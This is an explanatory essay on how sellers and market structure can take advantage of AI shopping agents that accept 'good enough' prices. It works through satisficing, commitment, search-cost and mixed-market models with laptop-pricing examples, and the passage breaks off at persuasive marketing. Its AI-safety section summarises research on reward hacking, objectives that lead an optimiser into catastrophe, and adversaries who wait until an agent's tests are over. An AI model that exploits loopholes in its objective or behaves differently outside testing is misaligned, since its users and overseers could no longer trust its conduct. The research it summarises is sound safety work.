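# How sellers and platforms exploit AI buyer agents that accept "good enough" offers

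## What is a satisficing buyer agent, and why would anyone build one?

A satisficing buyer agent is software that shops for a person and accepts any offer that meets a set standard, without seeking the best one. Suppose a user wants a laptop that is worth $1,000 to her and costs a seller $600 to supply. She sends an agent that accepts any price up to $900. A seller who knows this limit charges $900, and the agent buys the laptop.

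The user pays $900 for something worth $1,000 to her, so she comes out $100 ahead, while the seller makes a $300 profit. Economists call these gains surplus, which is value minus price for the buyer and price minus cost for the seller. This sale creates $400 of surplus, and the seller gets three quarters of it. He would also have made money at $700, and the user would then have kept $300.

Her value, $1,000, is the most the purchase is worth to her. The agent's acceptance threshold is the highest price it will accept, here $900. The threshold comes from an aspiration, the outcome the agent aims to reach, which a user can state as a target or a range. "A working laptop for $900 or less" is an aspiration, and its price limit is the threshold. A spending cap is the most the agent is authorized to pay. Suppose the user set a cap of $1,200 months ago for purchases of all kinds. That cap wasn't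 based on what a laptop is worth to her, and if the agent paid $1,200 for one, she would be $200 worse off than with no laptop. Suppose also that other shops sell the same laptop for $750.

| What people mean | Amount | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worth (value) | $1,000 | Above what price would she rather go without? |
| Target (aspiration, which fixes the threshold) | $900 | What price counts as good enough? |
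| Limit (spending cap) | $1,200 | How much may the agent spend? |
| Market price | $750 | What do other sellers ask? |

People often confuse these numbers. "Get me a laptop, up to $1,000" could refer to the user's value, target or limit, and an agent that guesses wrong will accept prices she would have turned down. The cap can also be lower than the threshold. With a cap of $850, the agent would have to refuse the $900 offer even though its threshold allows it.

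### Simon's rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows his options, ranks every outcome and picks the top one. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a much cruder scoring, in which an outcome gets a 1 if it is satisfactory and a 0 if it is not. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. A buyer wants a low price instead, so the laptop agent scores a price of $900 or less as 1 and a higher price as 0.

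Simon wrote that a psychologist would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable offers at the aspiration level, while an economist would draw it at the price where the owner does not care whether he sells or keeps the house. In the laptop case, the aspiration level is $900, and the price where the buyer does not care whether she buys is $1,000.

The obvious objection is that $25,000 for the house is better than $16,000, yet both score 1. Simon gave two replies. First, offers may arrive one at a time, so that the owner must accept or reject each before he sees the next. He then takes the first satisfactory offer and never has to compare it with a better one. Second, extra money may matter less and less to him, in which case a step from 0 to 1 is a fair approximation of his real preferences. The second reply is weak for someone buying a laptop, since the 150th dollar she saves is worth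 about as much to her as the first, so the argument for satisficing in her case depends on offers arriving one at a time.

It also rests on the effort saved. Simon tried his method on two chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight a side, allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, but he cut this to fewer than 100 lines of play by looking for a good move instead of the best one. He added that aspirations tend to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so a seller who asks too much eventually asks for less.

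An appendix to the article shows how to calculate the threshold. If the owner knows how likely each offer is on each day, he can work backwards from the last day, setting each day's acceptance price equal to the price he can expect if he waits. The same method works for a laptop buyer who has three days to shop and gets one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $700 and $1,000. She can't go back to an offer she has refused. On day three she must buy and can expect to pay $850, so on day two she should accept $850 or less. Half the time she gets such an offer, at $775 on average, and half the time she waits and pays $850 on average. Her expected price if she waits past day one is therefore $812.50, which is her threshold for that day. Under these conditions no other rule gets her a lower expected price, so using a threshold can be the best way to buy. Simon pointed out that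 the calculation needs nearly complete information about future offers. A person without it starts with high standards and adjusts them as offers come in.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than sixty years of research, concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where she does not.

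*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) argues that, for learning agents, satisficing is a distinct goal and not just a way to optimise with less effort, because the agent aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently once it is inside that range. The paper's learning rule scores each option by multiplying the share of past trials spent on it by the amount its results exceed or miss the aspiration level. While every option falls short, the options tried most often get the worst scores, so the agent moves on to others. Once an option clears the level, repeated use raises its score and the agent stays with it. The paper shows that if the level is too high, the agent never stops exploring. A laptop-buying agent that insists on a price of $550 from sellers whose costs are $600 is in the same position.

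### Three ways to build the buyer

A programmer can turn "a laptop for $900 or less" into three different agents. Suppose three shops sell the same laptop for $880, $760 and $820, and the agent finds them in that order.

An agent that follows the rule from Simon's house sale stops at the first acceptable offer, so it pays $880 and never sees the other two. Because the outcome depends on the order of the listings, whoever arranges them influences the price.

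An agent can also read every offer and treat all the acceptable ones as equal, as the 0-or-1 score implies. It then ignores price differences among offers under $900 and chooses by delivery date, by seller rating or at random. A random pick among these three shops costs $820 on average.

A comparing buyer looks at every price and takes the lowest, $760, as long as it is under a cap of $900. The cap can rule offers out, but it doesn't affect which of the permitted offers the agent prefers. On price, this agent is a maximiser, meaning that it picks the option that scores highest on its objective, in this case paying little. The user may have given it exactly the same instruction she would give an agent that accepts an offer of $880 and stops looking.

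An agent satisfices on price only if it stops early or is indifferent among acceptable prices. It can satisfice on price and maximise something else, or do the reverse, such as accepting any laptop with enough memory and then looking for the cheapest. When a single shop makes a single offer of $900, all three agents pay it, so the design makes no difference.

### Why a designer might not want a maximiser

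Saving effort is a good reason for a person to satisfice, but a weaker one for software that can read hundreds of price lists in a minute. AI safety researchers give a different reason. Nobody can write down everything a user cares about, and an agent that pursues an incomplete objective to the extreme may harm whatever the objective leaves out. *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Similarly, a shopping agent whose only objective is a low price has no reason to avoid a shop that looks fraudulent or a machine without a warranty.

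*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a very slightly wrong objective is enough to make harder optimisation harmful. One of its illustrations is a railway junction with two switches and two approaching trains. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9 when both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 when one of them turns, and 0 when both turn and collide. The agent's ratings match on the first three settings but put the collision at 1.0, so the harder it optimises, the more certain the collision becomes. More generally, if people regard no state of the world as perfect, there is an objective with this effect that misrates only one state.

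An agent can also fail when its list of concerns is right. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and cares about the same two things as its owners, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it trades one against the other at the wrong rate, its preferred plan can be to serve as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction. Cross and colleagues prove that bad objectives exist, but they acknowledge that they do not estimate how often training would produce one.

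Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine what an agent gains by holding back. In their model, a very capable agent that maximises a fixed, imperfect objective over outcomes tends to cause catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe but useless. They penalise the agent for straying from the behaviour of an uninformed one, and prove that with a suitable objective and the right strength of penalty it does better than the uninformed agent. They call this Goldilocks' Law. They also concede that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that holding an agent back limits the good it can do.

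These models concern agents far more capable than buying a laptop requires, so they are a weak reason for paying $900. But the same pattern applies to a buyer agent. Its score leaves something out, and searching for the highest score leads to the cases where that omission matters most.

Taylor's quantilizer is one proposal for limiting that search. It ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as what human shoppers ordinarily do, and picks at random from the top few per cent. An action that is rare in the base distribution is still fairly rare among the agent's choices, so the agent is unlikely to pick a strange option that scores well by mistake.

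Settling for "good enough" does not by itself make an agent safe. Suppose the railway agent chooses at random among all the settings it rates at 0.7 or more. If three settings pass and one of them causes a collision, the trains will crash a third of the time. That is better than a certain crash, but still an unacceptable risk for a railway.

SatisfIA, a research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research under Jobst Heitzig, tries to deal with this by dropping the objective function. Its designers state goals as ranges into which certain quantities should fall. For example, they would tell a system that manages the climate to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than to maximise some function of temperature and GDP. Ranges are usually easier to reach than a maximum, so the agent has several ways to succeed, and the designers want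 it to choose a safer one. They describe this as "fundamentally different" from satisficing. In their account, a satisficer still has a score where higher is better and only stops short of the maximum, so it remains exposed to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The difference is smaller in practice than the phrase suggests. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) present the project's algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. At each step the agent works out which expected results it can still reach, picks actions that keep the expected total inside the desired set, and uses any remaining freedom to meet other criteria, such as avoiding side effects or staying close to a default behavior. They note that when the goal is a single quantity with a minimum and no upper limit, the agent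 starts out as a kind of satisficer, but may move away from that as its ranges shrink over time.

Their paper also has a shopping example in which an agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most €1 each. A total of €7 fulfils this aspiration, and so does €10. The goal doesn't favour the cheaper basket, although a designer could add a criterion that does, since aspirations can cover several quantities at once. The dispute over whether such an agent "really" satisfices hardly matters to the fruit seller, because the agent will pay €1 apiece.

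### The trouble with a standard that others can see

The safety argument assumes that the world does not react to the agent. A badly rated railway setting is a trap, but nobody put it there after studying the agent. Simon's appendix likewise assumes that the chance of each offer on a given day does not depend on the owner's acceptance price. The laptop buyer's $812.50 threshold was right only because offers stayed evenly spread between $700 and $1,000.

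Sellers adjust their prices to what they know the agent will accept. A seller with costs of $600 profits at any price above that, but if he knows the agent will take $900, he has no reason to ask for $750. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term adversarial Goodhart for cases in which other agents deliberately manipulate the measure that an agent relies on. Here the measure is "under $900", which was supposed to stand for "a decent deal", and a seller who knows the limit can price just within it and keep most of the gain. Testing may not reveal the problem. An agent could look thrifty when tested on ordinary price lists, and *Embedded Agency* points out that an adversary does better to wait until the tests are over.

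SatisfIA designs satisficing agents in the hope that they will be safer and perhaps also more predictable. A fixed, legible standard helps engineers check what an agent will do, but it is also what a seller would most like to know. How much the user loses as a result depends on how well the seller can find out the standard and whether the user can buy from anyone else.

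## Is a known threshold a weakness against a single seller?

Suppose the seller knows the agent's threshold exactly, no other shop has the laptop, and he offers it at a take-it-or-leave-it price. The agent can still do better than a maximiser.

The laptop still costs the seller $600 and is worth $1,000 to the user. A maximiser buys whenever buying beats going without, so it accepts $999 to gain $1, and a seller who knows the user's value asks $999. An agent with a firm threshold of $900 refuses that price. The seller can then make a $300 profit at $900 or no profit at all, so he asks $900. If the threshold is $700, he asks $700, because a $100 profit is still better than none. If it is below $600, he would lose money on the sale, so there is no deal.

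| Buyer's agent | Price | User keeps | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser, seller knows the value is $1,000 | $999 | $1 | $399 |
| Firm threshold of $900 | $900 | $100 | $300 |
| Firm threshold of $700 | $700 | $300 | $100 |
| Firm threshold of $599 | no sale | $0 | $0 |

The best threshold against this seller is therefore just above his cost. A maximiser also has a highest acceptable price, the user's full value. If the seller knows her limit, no other sensible limit would cost the user more.

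If both kinds of agent would end up buying, the cost of satisficing is easy to write down:

loss = threshold − price a maximiser would have paid

For the $900 threshold, this gives a loss of $900 − $999 = −$99, so the user gains $99 by satisficing. If a maximiser could have bought the laptop elsewhere for $750, the same threshold would cost the user $150.

All of this depends on the threshold being a commitment, which means that the buyer can't abandon it later and the seller knows this. If the seller suspects that the agent will eventually accept $999, he has no reason to ask for less.

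### When the seller has to guess

Sellers seldom know what a purchase is worth to a particular customer, and a maximiser benefits from their ignorance. Suppose the seller thinks the user's value is equally likely to be anything from $600 to $1,200. If he asks a price p, the chance of a sale is (1,200 − p)/600 and his profit on a sale is p − 600. His expected profit is

(p − 600) × (1,200 − p) / 600

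which is zero at both ends of the range and highest in the middle, at $900. There he sells half the time and makes $300 on each sale, for an average of $150. Asking $800 or $1,000 would bring him about $133.

Two users each value the laptop at $1,000. The first user's agent is a maximiser and now pays $900, so she keeps $100. If the seller knows that the second user's agent will accept $950, he charges it $950. The second user then keeps only $50, so the formula gives a loss of $50. With a known threshold of $850, she would keep $150, a gain of $50 over the first user.

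A known limit can also make a sale possible. Suppose a user values the laptop at $850 and the seller offers it at $900. A maximiser refuses the offer, so she gains nothing. If her agent instead has a known threshold of $800, the seller drops his price to $800, she gains $50 and he makes $200. The formula doesn't cover this case, because the maximiser pays no price. In general, the two agents should be compared by how much the user gains with each.

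If the seller knows a user's "good enough" threshold, she keeps less than she would with a maximiser when the threshold is only slightly below her value, but she can keep more when it is well below. Averaged over all the values this seller considers possible, a maximiser's user keeps $75. If every user instead set a threshold $50 below her value and the seller knew each one, they would keep about $46 on average. The gap would have to be about $88 for them to break even.

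### Schelling on tying your own hands

Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the power to bind oneself is a form of bargaining power. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000. Simply saying so wouldn't convince the seller, who knows the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would refuse. A seller who has seen the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house, and will take the money unless he is angry enough to refuse out of spite.

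Another of Schelling's buyers closely resembles a shopping agent. A board of directors authorizes him to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more". The directors can't meet again for several months, he can't exceed his authority, and the seller knows all this. Schelling wrote that the buyer "wins" unless the seller has already committed himself to $19,000.

The tactic works only if the seller knows about the buyer's limit and believes it. Otherwise the buyer gives up flexibility and gets nothing in return. Schelling thought that people find it hard to commit to an arbitrary figure, because the other side can always ask why it shouldn't be slightly different, and that round numbers and principles are easier to stick to. This matters less for software, which can stick to $903.17 as easily as to $900, but the seller still has to believe that the program won't change its limit.

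Even a written contract can be cancelled. In the house example, the seller could offer the person who took the bet a small sum to release the buyer. If that person refuses, the seller can sell the house for $16,000, and that person gets nothing from the bet. The buyer has only moved the negotiation to someone else, hoping this person will be harder to reach or less willing to concede. A shopping agent's user is usually much easier to reach than a board that won't meet for months.

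Schelling also mentioned agents whose rewards depend more on reaching agreement than on the terms. For them, even the worst deal they are allowed to accept may be much better than no deal. A developer who scores a shopping agent mainly on completed purchases risks building in the same weakness.

### Does the seller need to see the instructions?

Later economists studied this tactic as strategic delegation, in which a player has an agent act for her and chooses the agent's contract partly for its effect on the other side. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a way for a player to commit to a strategy.

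The strongest result concerns contracts that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players can act through agents under such contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with agents. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player gains by changing course at any stage, which rules out empty threats.

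In the laptop sale, every price between $600 and $1,000 is Pareto-optimal, because any price cut takes from the seller exactly what it saves the buyer. If the theorem carries over to this sale, visible contracts could support a price of $610 or $990. Either the buyer or the seller can commit through such contracts by using them well.

Hidden instructions are weaker because changing a limit the seller can't see doesn't change his price. Suppose he asks $950. The user would rather buy the laptop at that price than go without, so she has no reason to tell her agent to refuse. The seller can work this out, so he treats the agent as he would treat the user.

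Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that unobservable contracts can't serve as commitments, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes (those where no player gains by changing only his own strategy), if two conditions hold. It must be common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do his job, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. If they fail, a contract written only to motivate an agent or share risk with him may also commit him, even if no outsider has read it.

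His theorem also leaves a gap that matters for take-it-or-leave-it offers. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, pointed out that Katz compared Nash equilibria, which can include outcomes that depend on threats nobody would carry out. In their example, a proposer makes a low or a high offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets $5 and she gets $1, and the high offer reverses these amounts. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who plays for herself would accept the low offer, so the proposer makes it and she gets $1.

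If the responder hires an agent whom she pays only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and the proposer can see this tough contract, he makes the high offer. She then gets $5 instead of $1, before she pays the agent, and he gets $1 instead of $5. If he sees only that she has hired someone, he has to guess whether the contract is tough or weak. Under a weak contract, her other option in the example, the agent accepts any offer. A low offer then earns the proposer $5 times the chance that the contract is weak, while a high offer earns him a certain $1, so he makes the high offer if he thinks the probability that the contract is tough is at least four fifths. In some equilibria she hires an agent and gets the high offer, and in others she hires nobody because he would assume that her agent was weak.

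Koçkesen and Ok think the equilibria with an agent are more reasonable. A responder would waste money by paying an agent to accept an offer she could have accepted herself, so the proposer should infer that the agent has tough orders.

This inference is less convincing for shopping software, because people mostly use it to save time. Koçkesen and Ok leave convenience out of their model by assuming that the agent's only function is to make decisions. So a seller learns very little about how tough a shopping agent's orders are just from seeing that a buyer uses one.

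Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found in *Unobserved Delegation* that unobserved delegation can help a player, depending on whether the player gives the agent instructions or incentives, whether the game may repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

### When the user can change her mind

Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the player and her agent can't renegotiate their contract once the game has started. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that when two firms compete, their managers' contracts keep their strategic value even if the owners can revise them before they become common knowledge. Likewise, a user can change her agent's limit as often as she likes before the seller sees it. But the limit is a weaker commitment if she can raise it after her agent has refused an offer.

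Many users would want to be able to override their agent. The agent reports that it turned down a laptop at $999, and the user taps a button to buy it anyway. Suppose the seller can name only one price. If the agent's threshold is $900, asking $900 earns him a certain $300, while asking $999 earns him about $400 if she overrides the agent and nothing if she doesn't. He should ask $999 if he thinks the chance of an override is above three quarters. With a $700 threshold, he risks only $100 by asking $999, so a chance of one quarter is enough. With a $610 threshold, he needs a chance of only about one in forty. A lower threshold would save her more, but it must also be clearer to the seller that she can't override it. If he can offer a lower price after a refusal, he loses nothing by trying $999 first.

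### What people do with a visible minimum

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested a very similar situation on 288 participants in a laboratory in Jena, Germany. A proposer offered a responder a share of €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so the pair gained €10 by agreeing. In the ordinary game, the responder chose her minimum in secret. In another version, the proposer saw a binding minimum before making his offer, much as a seller might see a firm threshold. If both players are selfish, the responder should then set her minimum at €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 he would get without a deal.

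No responder asked for €10, and most set a minimum close to an even split. Visible commitments still raised responders' earnings by an average of €1.24 across the versions of the game that allowed them, and the advantage grew with practice. By the last of the sixteen rounds, when only responders could commit, they earned about €2.30 more than responders in the ordinary game.

Proposers' earnings by then were not significantly different from those in the ordinary game. Responders gained largely because agreements were about 21 percentage points more likely. People often reject low offers in the ordinary game, and a proposer who can see the responder's minimum knows which offers to avoid. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain why responders asked for so little. Those motives may be absent when one program sets the threshold and another sets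 the price, so the results are better evidence that visible limits work than of how much an AI agent could gain.

Paid delegates can have a similar effect. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, studied them in the same kind of game. Chlaß and Miettinen report that in that study, either side benefited from sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see.

### Unknown costs and deadlock

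A threshold of $610 gets the user an excellent deal if the seller's costs are $600, but no deal if they are $650. Suppose she knows only that his costs are equally likely to be anything from $600 to $1,000. She then has to guess his costs, much as the seller had to guess her value. A threshold of $800 gets her the laptop half the time and saves her $200 when it does, for an average gain of $100. At $700 she would save $300 but buy only a quarter of the time, so her average gain would fall to $75. The best threshold is $800, but even then she misses every sale where his costs are between $800 and $1,000, although both could have gained.

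A deal can also fail when costs are low if the seller has made his own commitment. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter. Each is bound by an offer once they sign it, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the buyer has signed for $700 and the seller for $950, there is no sale and they lose $400 of surplus.

The economist Vincent Crawford gave the first formal analysis of this danger in 1982. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) reworks Crawford's model with two players who divide a pie of size 1. They announce their demands at the same time, and if the demands add up to more than 1, each player must either stick to his demand or back down. Backing down carries either no penalty or a penalty larger than the whole pie. Each player independently faces the penalty with probability q and learns only whether he faces it himself.

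A player who draws the high cost never gives way, so the talks fail if both players draw it after making incompatible demands. If each draws it with probability q, then for any q between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the talks deadlock with probability q². If q is 0.3, that is a 9% chance. Each player takes the risk because he may be stuck with his demand while the other is free to yield. When q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. Commitments that seldom hold therefore don't guarantee agreement, because they make an aggressive demand less risky.

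Dutta also finds that the two players avoid deadlock if the cost of backing down can take any value in a range, is the same for both, and becomes almost fully known to them before they decide whether to yield. A greedier demand makes it harder for the other player to concede, so each would rather be the one who asked for less.

In another version of the Jena experiment, both sides could commit at the same time. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing in theory, but they did it anyway. By the end, almost everyone on both sides was asking for €5 or €6, and hardly any deals failed. For the laptop, an even split of the surplus means a price of $800, but two agents can find that price only if they know both the seller's cost and the user's value.

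Shops often commit in advance by posting one price for everybody. Schelling observed that a negotiator with many other deals at stake can credibly refuse a concession, because he would have to offer it to everyone else. A shop with thousands of customers is in that position, unlike a person buying one laptop. If the shop charges everyone $900, a firm threshold of $700 won't lower the price, and the user has to find another seller or go without.

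## Does competition between sellers protect a buyer that stops at good enough?

Suppose a second shop starts selling the laptop, also at a cost of $600. How much this helps the user depends mainly on how other people's agents shop.

If two shops sell the same product and every buyer compares prices, neither can keep charging $900. One cuts its price to $899 and takes all the customers, the other cuts to $898, and this continues until the price reaches $600, below which they would sell at a loss. Economists call this Bertrand competition. But if every agent picks a shop at random and accepts any price up to $900, a shop that cuts its price to $899 wins no extra customers, because no agent sees both prices. Each shop therefore charges $900 and loses no customers.

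*Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) derives both outcomes in a model of a market with shopping software. In the second case, the shops charge $900 without needing to collude, and adding more shops would not lower the price. This case is relevant to real markets because AI agents have tended to take the first proposal they receive.

### How a small search cost can remove competition

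Peter Diamond's *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971) shows that even a more careful buyer, who gets another quote whenever it is worth the trouble, may pay the monopoly price rather than a price close to cost.

Suppose many shops sell the laptop for $700, and each extra quote costs a buyer $5 in time or fees. A shop that asks $704 keeps all its customers, since nobody spends $5 to save $4. The other shops can do the same, so they all ask $704. Once buyers expect that price, a shop can ask $708, and so on. Anderson and Renault (2016), in *Firm pricing with consumer search*, describe prices as "ratcheted up" by the search cost. Prices stop rising only at the monopoly price, which here is the full $1,000 the laptop is worth to the user. A search cost of five cents leads to the same price as one of $5. Because all the shops end up charging the same, nobody pays for a second quote. The argument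 assumes that the first quote is free, since a buyer who expected to pay the laptop's full value to her would not spend anything to start shopping.

In his original version, Diamond proved that the price reaches this level, which maximises the shops' joint profit, in finite time. Each buyer visits one shop per period and either buys or leaves. Buyers who leave raise the highest price they will accept, and new buyers adjust theirs towards what recent prices would justify.

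He also admitted that he chose many of his assumptions to keep the mathematics tractable, such as the assumption that a shop's past prices don't affect its share of customers. He expected that if expensive shops lost future customers, the price would settle between cost and the monopoly price. Other changes to the model also help buyers. Menzio and Trachter (2015) assume that some of the buyers' visits lead to one large seller and the rest to many small ones, and find that buyers then keep part of the gains from trade. Anderson and Renault point out that people also search for a product that suits them better, which makes shops compete again.

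In Diamond's market, buyers with a firm price limit can pay less than buyers who search optimally. If every agent refuses to pay more than $900, the price stops rising at $900, while optimal searchers end up paying $1,000. The limit has to stay fixed, because one based on recent prices would rise with them. Diamond came close to this point in an aside about "tourists", who arrive with the same price limits each time because they have no local information. He suspected that their presence might lower the price for residents, but he didn't work it out.

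### The best threshold for a buyer who pays to search

The careful buyer also has a threshold, but she calculates it from the prices she expects to find. She should keep looking as long as the expected saving from one more quote exceeds its cost, so her threshold is the price at which the two are equal:

cost of one more quote = expected saving from one more quote

Suppose prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $700 and $1,000, and that there are always more shops to try. If the lowest price she has found is r, the chance that the next shop is cheaper is (r − 700)/300. When it is cheaper, she saves (r − 700)/2 on average. The expected saving is therefore

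(r − 700)² / 600

This gives a threshold of $760 if a quote costs her $6, and $706 if it costs six cents. At $900, one more quote would save her about $67 on average, so stopping there makes sense only if a quote costs her at least that much.

Ellison (2022), in *Consumer Search*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, gives the rule for any spread of prices. For a buyer who wants a single item, the expected saving at price r is

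V(r) = ∫ F(x) dx

where F(x) is the chance that a shop charges x or less, and the integral runs from the lowest price in the market up to r.

A maximiser with search costs and a satisficer can therefore behave identically on any given day, but their thresholds respond differently when the market changes. If all the shops cut their prices by $50, the maximiser's threshold falls by $50 and the satisficer's stays at $900. In Diamond's market, this hurts the maximiser. When every shop charges $950 and a quote costs $5, her threshold is $955, so a shop can raise its price again without losing her.

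### A market with both kinds of buyer

In real markets, some people compare prices and some don't. *A Model of Sales* (Varian, 1980) studied such a market, with informed and uninformed consumers, and found that shops choose their prices at random. The same method works for the laptop.

Suppose there are two shops and 100 buyers. Fifty buyers compare both prices and take the lower one. The other fifty are satisficers that accept any price up to $900, and 25 of them go to each shop first. Since neither shop gains by asking more than $900, the satisficers always buy at the first shop they visit.

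No fixed price is stable. If both shops charge $900, either can cut its price by a dollar and win all fifty comparing buyers. If both charge $600, they make no profit, and either could do better by charging $900 to its own 25 satisficers. At any price in between, each shop gains by undercutting the other. So each shop has to keep its price unpredictable, which it can do by drawing its price at random. The steps below show which prices it uses and how often.

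1. A shop that charges $900 sells only to its own 25 satisficers, because the other shop is almost certainly cheaper. It makes 25 × $300 = $7,500.
2. A shop with the lowest possible price sells to its 25 satisficers and all fifty comparing buyers. To make $7,500 from 75 sales it needs $100 on each, so it never charges less than $700.
3. A shop will only mix between prices that earn it the same profit. At any price p from $700 to $900, therefore, (p − 600) × (25 + 50 × the chance that the rival charges more) must equal $7,500.

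Solving the last equation gives

chance that the rival charges more than p = 150/(p − 600) − 1/2

This is 1 at $700, one half at $750 and 0 at $900. Satisficers pay the average price under this rule, which is $600 + $150 × ln 3, or about $765. The two shops together earn $15,000, about $8,240 of it from the satisficers. The other $6,760 comes from the fifty comparing buyers, or about $135 each, so they pay about $735 on average.

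So the comparing buyers protect the satisficers, who would pay $900 if they were alone in the market. They save $135 each without looking at a second price. But the comparing buyers, who would pay $600 if they were alone, pay $135 more because the satisficers are there. Kephart and Greenwald (2001), in *Shopbot Economics*, describe this as a negative externality, meaning a cost that some people's choices impose on others. In their model, the sellers' combined profit depends on the share of buyers who take only one quote, and the number of sellers makes no difference to it. For the laptop, this gives a simple formula for the average price across all buyers:

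average price = $600 + $300 × share of satisficers

| Satisficers' share of buyers | Range of prices | Satisficers pay | Comparing buyers pay | Average over all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $616 to $900 | $649 | $628 | $630 |
| 50% | $700 to $900 | $765 | $735 | $750 |
| 90% | $845 to $900 | $871 | $862 | $870 |

If half the buyers are satisficers, a user who switches her own agent to comparing prices saves only about $30. The simple loss formula, threshold minus the price a maximiser would have paid, gives $165, which overstates the loss here because competition keeps the satisficer's price below its threshold. If 90% of buyers are satisficers, switching saves her only about $9 and mostly benefits other buyers, even though everyone would pay $270 less on average if they all switched.

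She can get almost all of the $30 without comparing prices every time. Suppose her agent accepts $750 or less at the first shop, visits the second only if the first charges more, and then takes the cheaper of the two. It stops at the first shop half the time, and she pays about $737 on average.

Comparing quotes also tends to remove the reason to compare them when each quote costs something. Anderson and Renault consider buyers who must decide how many quotes to request before they see any. If everyone asked for at least two, prices would fall to sellers' costs, and a second quote would no longer be worth paying for. Some buyers must therefore get only one quote, however little quotes cost. Ryan (2011), in *A Satisficing Model of Consumer Behavior*, finds a related effect in a model where shopping involves many small decisions. Satisficing changes the prices firms choose, and those prices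 can make satisficing a reasonable way to shop, possibly at a higher price than under Bertrand competition.

### Why the source of the threshold matters

The fifty satisficers pay $765 because their $900 threshold does not depend on what other shops charge. Suppose they calculated the threshold from market prices instead, and each extra quote cost them $10. Ellison presents a model by Stahl that covers this case, in which some buyers see every price and others search optimally at a cost.

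A shop can now charge only so much before its visitors leave to get another quote. With two shops and half the buyers comparing, a buyer quoted the highest price in the market would save, on average, about 45% of that price's margin over the shop's cost by getting one more quote. That saving has to equal the $10 cost of getting the quote, so the highest margin is about $22. Prices then run from about $607 to $622. The fifty buyers with a search cost pay $612 on average, and the comparing buyers pay $610.

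The fifty buyers still buy at the first shop they visit, as the satisficers did, so a record of their purchases would look the same. They pay $153 less because they would leave if a shop asked for $650. As the search cost approaches zero, so does the shops' margin. This depends on some buyers seeing every price. Without them, the market works as in Diamond's model and the price rises to $1,000.

### Do more shops help?

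More shops help the comparing buyers but hurt the satisficers. If half the buyers are satisficers with a fixed threshold of $900, moving from two shops to ten cuts the comparing buyers' average price from $735 to $667 and raises the satisficers' from $765 to $833. With nine rivals, a shop has little chance of being the cheapest, so it more often stops competing for the comparing buyers and charges the satisficers who visit it close to $900. Anderson and Renault report this pattern for a fixed mix of buyers. If each new shop instead brings its own uninformed customers, both groups pay more.

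Prices for the same product do vary in practice. A study by Baye, Morgan and Scholten, described in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes (2014), looked at 1,000 consumer electronics products on a price comparison site. When two firms listed a product, the second-lowest price was 22% above the lowest, and with 17 firms the gap was 3.5%. The differences persisted over time. This is hard to reconcile with Diamond's model, in which every shop charges the same price, and fits a mixed market better.

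Buyers don't always take the lowest price they have seen. Lecture slides from Columbia University (2017) summarise data on online book purchases, in which people bought from the cheapest shop 63% of the time. They paid $2.60 more on average than the lowest available price, and $1.99 more than the lowest price among the shops they had visited. They may have had other reasons for choosing a shop, such as trust. An agent that compares offers can avoid the extra $1.99 only if it is instructed to ignore those reasons.

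Satisficers' protection also depends on shops charging everyone the same price. A shop that could recognise each kind of agent would charge satisficers $900 and compete at $600 for buyers that compare prices. All of the sellers' profit would then come from satisficers, though Kephart and Greenwald observe that the total would be the same as before.

### Sellers who influence the standard

So far the threshold has been fixed, but sellers may try to raise it. Papi (2017), in *Price Competition with Satisficing Consumers*, models two firms that each choose a price and a high or low level of marketing. The marketing works by persuasion, such as showing a product beside a clearly worse one or announcing that stock is running out.

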